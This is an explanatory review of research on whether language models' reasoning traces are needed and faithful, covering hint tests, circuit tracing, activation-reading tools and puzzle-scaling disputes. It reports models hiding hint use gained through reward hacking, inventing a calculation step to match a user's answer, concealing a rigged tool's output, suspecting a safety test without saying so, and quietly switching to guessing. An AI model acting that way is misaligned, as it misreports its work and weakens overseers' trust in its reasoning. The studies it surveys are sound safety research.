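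The experiment shows that a transformer can gain a lot of accuracy from a trace with no relevant content, so a gain alone isn't evidence that the content matters. It is weaker evidence about whether large language models use what they write. The models in the experiment had about 380 million parameters, a vocabulary of 944 tokens and no experience of ordinary language. All their mazes were the same size, so the theorems about ever-longer inputs don't imply that the log had to carry information. And in the shuffled training data, attending to the log's meaning never helped, whereas a language model has learned from trillions of tokens of text in which meaning usually helps to predict what comes next.

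The group got broadly similar results when it trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, in the same three ways. The finding is therefore less likely to be specific to tiny models, but it still concerns a model that researchers deliberately trained on irrelevant traces.

### Steps that change nothing

For models with ordinary training, researchers can alter one step of a trace at a time and see whether the answer moves. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this as follows:

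1. Cut the trace off after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full trace.
2. Slightly change the numbers in the step and record the probability again.
3. Repeat both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too.

score = ½ × (size of the change with earlier steps intact + size of the change with earlier steps altered)

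The first part of the score tests whether the model needs the step when the other steps are intact, and the second tests whether the step can lead to the answer when the others are unreliable. Suppose a model has written that 10% of 80 is 8, and the next step is "half of that is 4". Changing the 4 to a 5 lowers the probability of the answer, 12, from 0.9 to 0.6. If the 8 has also been altered, the same change lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.3. The step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.3 and 0.1, which is 0.2.

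Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers changed numbers earlier in the trace, and the model ignored a correct self-check that would have corrected it.

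The answer depends mostly on relatively few steps. In a 7-billion-parameter model working on AIME problems, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly ruined it. Quanta Magazine cited this study as evidence that some steps are idle, and it is equally good evidence that others matter. The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own traces with half the steps removed. Its traces on MATH problems then shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%.

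The score probably understates the importance of early steps. If a solution begins by setting up an equation, the model may be unable to guess the final answer with or without that step, so the step scores near zero even if everything later builds on it. Later steps did score higher on average. The deletion test partly addresses this problem, since low-scoring steps were dispensable once the later ones existed. But later steps often repeat earlier results, and the model might never have written the later steps without the ones that the researchers deleted.

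### Writing on after the answer is settled

A long trace might also contain text that didn't help produce the answer, because the model settled on its answer early and kept writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. They used a small program called a probe to read the model's activations, they made the model answer immediately, and they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge whether it had indicated an answer.

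On the easier questions, the probe was often correct from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over a trace, and took the difference between the two rates. A difference near zero means that the answer becomes clear in the text about as fast as it does in the activations.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
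|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 gave the final answer at least 90% confidence at the first step and never fell below that. One of these questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. But on a question about the programming language Python 3, the probe at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction switched to the other answer together.

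The model reconsidered or backtracked about half as often in the confident traces, at 0.020 times per step against 0.045 in the others. So these passages seem to have some connection with real uncertainty, which is evidence against treating every "wait" as an empty habit. The connection is loose, though, because within a single trace they didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's prediction.

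Checking an answer that was settled early can still be useful, because the check might turn up a mistake. Finding out whether such text does anything requires interfering with it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. After each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's activations, counted the answer as settled if that probability was above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated it yet. The activations and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, 58% were steps where the probability hardly changed while the text continued as if the model were still working towards an answer.

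Replacing the text of steps written after the answer was settled lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a step written after the answer was settled gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The cutting test is weaker evidence than the replacement test because these steps tend to come late, when the trace already contains most of the useful work.

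The two studies' results on difficulty are closer than their conclusions suggest. Boppana and colleagues found this kind of text mainly on easy questions, while Li, Yang and colleagues found it at all levels of difficulty. But the nine models' text and activations agreed on about 78% of steps on average on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test. Some of that agreement may be uninformative, because small models fail many of the GPQA questions, and a model that never finds the correct answer counts as agreeing when it neither settles on that answer nor states it. There are also large exceptions, such as ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles on which agreement was very low even though writing a trace improved accuracy a lot. A trace can therefore be useful overall even when its text is a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

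### Important steps look like the rest

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much a step in a written solution affects the answer. They had the model finish the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and called the step consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of its steps were consequential. The share was even lower in the longer traces it writes as a reasoning model.

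These steps are hard to identify from the text. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. Later it wrote, in almost the same words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best model scored about a ninth of the highest score the measurements allowed. Training models specifically for the task raised their scores to about half of that maximum on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but they reached only 10% to 20% of it on correct solutions. The readers were all language models, so people might do better, though the pair of sentences about the geometry problem suggests that people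 would struggle too.

The other 98% of steps may still be needed. Suppose a model writes out long multiplications and almost never makes a mistake. Its chance of success is close to 100% before it starts and after every line, so no line is consequential, but it couldn't do the multiplication without writing the lines. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example from logic. The same caution applies to another of their findings. With the reasoning mode on, 61% of solutions were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, up from 24% with it off, and they describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the chance of success at the first step assumes that the model will write the rest of its trace, so a model that is reliable with a trace may still fail without one.

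By this measure, answers to harder problems depend more on the intermediate steps. Nearly every solution on the AIME sets contained at least one consequential step, while many solutions to grade-school problems contained none. This agrees with DeepSeek-R1's results on GPQA-Diamond, where the probe was little better than chance at the start of the trace and improved as the trace went on.

How hard a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, using the same general-knowledge questions for which the full R1 had usually settled its answer early. The probe for the smaller model began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The smaller model presumably had to work out answers that the larger one could recall. So as models improve, they should need a trace for fewer of the questions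 people ask today, but an outcome reward does nothing to remove the text they no longer need.

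## Does the trace match the computation inside the model?

A trace can help produce an answer and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Suppose a user asks a model for 15% of 80 and adds that a professor thinks the answer is 13. The model writes "10% is 8, half of that is 5, so the total is 13" and answers 13. If a researcher changes the 5 to a 4, the model answers 12, so its answer depends on the trace. But the model may have written 5 only because 5 leads to the professor's answer. In that case, the professor's opinion influenced the answer through the trace, even though the trace mentions only arithmetic.

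Cutting or altering a trace tests only how the trace affects the answer. To judge whether the trace is faithful, researchers also need to know what made the model write it.

### Slipping a hint into the question

One way to find out is to plant a possible cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option.
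3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Only the switches count, because a model that ignored the hint has no influence to report.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues swayed the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

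Chen and colleagues also found that training with outcome rewards made models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising, since outcome rewards don't depend on the trace.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. The hint always pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that option after reading a hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The trace did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, as two models with 32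 billion parameters scored 81.0% and 56.3%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have been updated since then. Percentages from different hint tests therefore can't be compared directly.

Even with the same traces, the result depends on who or what does the judging. Young also tried a procedure that searched each trace for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the traces without any to a panel of three models:

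| Hint | Switches | Hint acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Hint acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone broke into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

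Nearly all the traces with the professor hint mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. Presumably many of the others noted the opinion, appeared to work the problem out independently, and reached the same answer as the professor. Such a trace counts as faithful only if mentioning the hint is enough. The choice of standard also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the keyword procedure, at 98.9%, and seventh under the judge, at 68.3%.

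Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. In another condition, Young only moved the target option to the top of the list, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If a similar number of the switches made when the hint was a supposed earlier answer would have happened without it, they would make up more than a quarter of those 650 cases. For those switches, a trace that left out the hint would be accurate.

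Models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules. Young cites a related result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may be more likely to mention something strange, such as a stolen answer key, than a remark that makes the problem easier. If so, many omissions are closer to inattention than to concealment.

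Users who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93.0% and zero. Final answers leave out most of the working whether or not there was a hint, so Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement seems too strong.

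### Omission and invention

The hint test treats failure to mention the hint as a sign of unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues instead that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that searching for particular words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

People leave out influences too. If a colleague says the answer is B, you may look at B again, notice a good reason for it, and choose B for that reason. Your written solution would include the reason but not the colleague's remark. It would be an incomplete account of how you reached the answer, but you would have used every step in it.

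This defence works less well for Young's results. The hinted option was always wrong, so any trace that reached it must have contained a mistake or a gap. The model may still have used the mistaken step to reach its answer, which would make the trace invalid but faithful. If the model instead settled on the option first and then made up a step to fit, the trace would be unfaithful. The two traces could be identical, so the hint test can't show which of the written steps were made up. It is still good evidence that traces leave out things that affected the answer.

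### Following the computation

Circuit tracing looks for the steps in the activations. It breaks activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Researchers build a second model that imitates the first by means of these features. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token:

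contribution of A to B = activity of A × strength of A's influence on B

Drawing these contributions as arrows gives a map of how the model got from the question to that token.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it explained the addition. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through its layers estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such a guide.

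The example shows that a model can be wrong about its own method. It is weaker evidence about traces, because the model wrote this explanation after answering. If it had written out the step of carrying the 1 before answering, it might well have used what it wrote. The method it did use also doesn't fit well with either side of the dispute about retrieval, since it is neither the schoolbook procedure nor a stored answer to 36 + 59.

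The researchers also examined the text the model wrote before its answer. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, they found features for the square root of 64 where the model wrote that step, so the trace was faithful there. When a problem needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't easily compute, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

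The researchers then added a hint to the cosine problem. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said that the result should be 4. Features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 led the model to write that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model changed its trace to reach the new number. On the square-root problem, however, it kept getting the correct root whatever the user suggested. The cosine result is stronger evidence of an invented step than any hint test could provide, because it shows the model working backwards from the answer to the step.

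Circuit tracing captures only a fraction of a model's computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the second model built to imitate the original. Failing to find a calculation is therefore weaker evidence than finding one that works backwards from an answer. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the traced computation for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a reasoning model's trace can run to thousands of words.

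### Putting activations into words

Natural language autoencoders, the tool that revealed unspoken reasoning about graders in Anthropic's models, are easier to use because they produce sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at a single token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training improves the reconstructor's guesses and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make good guesses possible. The measure of success is

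variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activations)

where each error is the average squared distance from the true activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The tools in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text. They also tested for a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words.

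In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to use a code tool for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different number. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and then looked back at its own result instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with circuit tracing and found that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. Those features outweighed a feature for the 92 in the tool's result when the model wrote its answer.

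The model's arithmetic was correct, but its account wrongly left the user to believe that the number came from the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model wrote the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the mismatch at that point and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They needed the second method because the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the model's input text, which anyone can check, but they had no such check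 for claims about the model's thinking.

Researchers have nevertheless used the tool to make discoveries that they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the idea that the user's first language was Russian kept appearing in the descriptions. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

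### Steps that never reach the page

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the ideas that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. For an activation in a middle layer, calculate how a tiny change to it would affect the last layer, both at the same token and at every later one.
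2. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a grid of numbers, J, that converts a change in the middle layer into its typical effect at the end.
3. Multiply a new activation by J, and apply the model's usual last step for turning activations into token probabilities.

In symbols, for an activation h,

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the model's own grid for scoring tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that this activation tends to make the model write, now or later. The average matters because the effect in a single text might be peculiar to that text.

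The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a small number of these words can describe. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As the model wrote the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens showed the result of each step of a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, in order. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 replaced it soon afterwards, and 49 appeared near the end.

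A number can appear in the activations without the model using it, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed the activations. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly "spider" and "ant" were present in the activations and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

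On 50 prompts of this kind, replacing the unspoken middle step with a random alternative produced the answer that matched the alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle steps worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8". This makes it less likely that the swaps work only because the direction for "ant" partly encodes "6".

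The J-space also seems to matter more than its size suggests. In a test with 90 prompts, the researchers found the pattern for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28%. When they swapped the outside part but held the J-space fixed, so that the change couldn't spread into it, the 28% fell to 6%.

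These experiments show that models do some calculations and inferences in several steps without writing any of them down. Anthropic's circuit tracing had found the same kind of chain in 2025, when a model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and replacing Texas with California inside the model changed the answer to Sacramento. Each link is a remembered fact, as a defender of the retrieval view can point out, but the model uses the first fact to look up the second, which it wouldn't do if it were retrieving a stored answer to the whole question. The chains are short, though, as one would expect from a model with a fixed number of layers, and they don't show that models use sound methods on hard problems.

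### What the model can report

In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The swap had changed the information behind the model's report but not the information that controlled its writing, so the report was wrong about the model's own behaviour.

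The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify a text's sentiment, find a quoted fact and answer multiple-choice questions about general knowledge almost as well as before. It got much worse at translation, analogies, writing sonnets and decoding simple ciphers. Its accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell from almost perfect to near zero when they used the widest band of layers.

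On grade-school math problems, suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance much more when it had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. This supports the comparison between a trace and notes on a whiteboard, and it suggests that the written steps help the model solve such problems, as they appear to.

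The trace can also omit information that affects behaviour. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise avoided. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool described the model's activations as reflecting a "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A person reading only the trace would have attributed the model's good behaviour to the reasons it gave, but its suspicion of a test may have been part of the cause.

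The lens can find only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, and many concepts take several. It shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, perhaps because there is nothing to find or because it can't read those layers. The researchers also tested whether the same exchange of concepts would work across several questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Models may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form that doesn't match the words for them, so the lens could miss much of their arithmetic.

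"Global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a theory that most processing in the human brain happens unconsciously in specialized systems, and that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them for speech, planning and reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, say they think the J-space resembles such a workspace in many ways, but they also point out differences. The brain keeps information active through loops of neurons, while a transformer passes it through the layers once for each token, though writing tokens and reading them back creates a loop of a kind. The J-space can hold about 25 words at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many of those words overlap and may amount to only about six ideas.

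Dehaene and Naccache compare the model's false account of its addition with the stories people make up about their own minds. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people explain choices they didn't make. A mistaken explanation therefore doesn't show that the model didn't reason. They add that people's introspection is real but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. If models are similar, a trace should be a better guide to a long calculation than to a quick judgement. The experiments on grade-school problems fit this, but the invented cosine shows that a trace can be false even when the model works through a problem in writing.

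### Detecting unfaithful traces

Tracing a model's activations by hand is too slow for everyday use, so researchers have begun to automate the comparison with the written trace. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, apply circuit tracing only to the most informative tokens in each sentence of a trace. They then build two networks of sentences, one from the traced circuits and one from the model's representation of the written text, and flag the trace as unfaithful if the two differ too much. On four sets of questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method was right 69% to 78% of the time, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text alone. The method transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects.

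*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens to compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question. It identifies the words that the lens shows more strongly in the faithful traces, then follows them through the layers and from the start of a trace to its end. Faithful traces tended to stay tied to the details of the question and to involve more checking towards the end. In unfaithful traces, words about explaining and reporting became dominant early.

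Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful traces and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Their method averaged 0.749 on traces from a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on traces from a Llama model. A language model that read only the text averaged about 0.58 on the Qwen3 traces.

Activations therefore add useful information, but not enough to certify that a trace is faithful. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful and that a detector correctly classifies 75% of the unfaithful traces and 75% of the faithful ones. It will flag 75 unfaithful traces and 225 faithful ones, so only a quarter of its warnings will be right. It will also miss 25 unfaithful traces.

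These scores also depend on the labels. Most of the test questions come from FaithCoT-Bench, where people labelled traces as unfaithful if they saw signs such as a justification added after the model had already chosen its answer. They judged only the text, so a detector that found a flaw they had missed would be marked wrong. Planted hints would give more reliable labels, because researchers would know at least one thing that had changed the answer.

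## Does the ability survive altered and longer problems?

Someone who knows long division can divide 84 by 7 or 8,463 by 7, whether the question is about apples or invoices. The same method works regardless of the names, numbers or length of the problem, so researchers can change these to test whether a model has learned a method. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was probably relying on something narrower, such as familiar wording. A small drop is weaker evidence, because longer problems offer more chances to make a mistake. Outsiders can also run these tests on commercial models, because the tests don't require access to the activations or the trace.

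### Four puzzles that can grow

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that the researchers could make larger without changing the logic:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of N disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time. A larger disk may never rest on a smaller one.
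- **Checker Jumping:** make N red and N blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
- **River Crossing:** get N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** restack N blocks into a given arrangement.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. They could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size.

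On the smallest puzzles, models with their reasoning mode off did as well as or better than reasoning models. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both scored close to zero. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and at only three pairs in River Crossing (11 crossings).

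The models' traces got longer as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they got shorter again, although most were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Even when the prompts for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping included a solution procedure, so that the models only had to follow it, the models still failed at about the same sizes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of AI, argued that even the newest reasoning models couldn't reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

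### Impossible crossings and a 15-disk tower

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mostly from the experiment's design. Lawsen credited Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing.

One correct objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

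Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit or stopped early to avoid it. To move N disks, you move the top N − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then put the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens a move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which is over the limit. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

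This explains the failures at 13 disks but not those at eight. Lawsen's first draft put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers objected. The revised reply suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. If a model had only cut its list short, the moves it did write would be correct.

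Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always managed this in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student's complaint that software could do the integrals in a maths exam. A correct program does contain the general method, but writing one is also a standard textbook exercise.

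### How small errors add up

Suppose a model chooses the right move with probability p each time and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of a flawless run is p^(2^N − 1):

| Disks | Moves | Flawless run at 99.9% per move | Flawless run at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically 0 |
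| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly squares the chance of success, so a model that knew the method but slipped on one move in 100 would seem to collapse between five and eight disks. This is a problem for *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which takes gradual decline as the sign of genuine reasoning and sudden collapse as the sign of pattern matching. The paper gives the same formula for the puzzle, and the formula predicts a sudden collapse even for a solver whose skill never changes.

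Some critics blamed the slips on random token selection. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so it always picked the most probable token. The model still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, so randomness had helped slightly. This rules out sampling as the cause, but not the build-up of errors, because a model's most probable move can also be wrong one time in 100.

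The position of the first mistake is better evidence against a simple build-up of errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, a longer puzzle wouldn't bring the first mistake earlier. And if one move in 40 were wrong, as the eight-disk runs suggest, a model would solve five disks only about 46% of the time, not almost always. So the models seem to get worse at individual moves as the tower grows, although the method stays the same. Small slips can't explain the failures on River Crossing either, since a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete 11 crossings 90% of the time.

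Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked the model for only a few moves at a time, starting each time from the position it had reached, so output length was no longer an obstacle. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves that led back to earlier positions.

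River Crossing went very differently once the researchers used only solvable cases. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the kind Apple had used for three pairs, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair solution takes 197 trips but is repetitive, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back each time. So a long solution doesn't by itself make a puzzle too hard for a model, and a puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty.

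The critics were therefore right about much of River Crossing, but Apple was right that output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) supports Apple on this point. It used newly generated problems and left out any whose solution would exceed a model's output limit, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 56% on the hardest set.

### Shorter traces on harder problems

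Tal Linzen's lab at New York University found a possible reason traces shrink. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave models a made-up grammar and asked whether it could produce a given string of symbols. For example, if S can become A B, A can become x, and B can become y, the grammar produces "xy" but not "yx". The test grammars had up to several hundred rules, and the strings up to 50 symbols.

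Standard methods for this task take about eight times as much work when the string is twice as long. The models' traces grew much more slowly, peaked early at around a tenth of the token limit, and then shrank. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% accuracy where guessing would give 50%, but every model fell to near chance on the largest grammars.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the traces of the GPT-4.1 models into those that applied the grammar's rules and those that guessed from superficial features. The models guessed more often as the strings got longer, and the switch came at about the string length where their traces began to shrink. One model correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. The researchers call the switch to guessing "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the answer can't tell that the model has stopped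 trying to work it out.

OpenAI hides the traces of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers could only infer from the traces' shrinking length that these models also switched to guessing. The inference is reasonable, but the GPT-4.1 models were not reasoning models, and the two groups may shorten their traces for different reasons.

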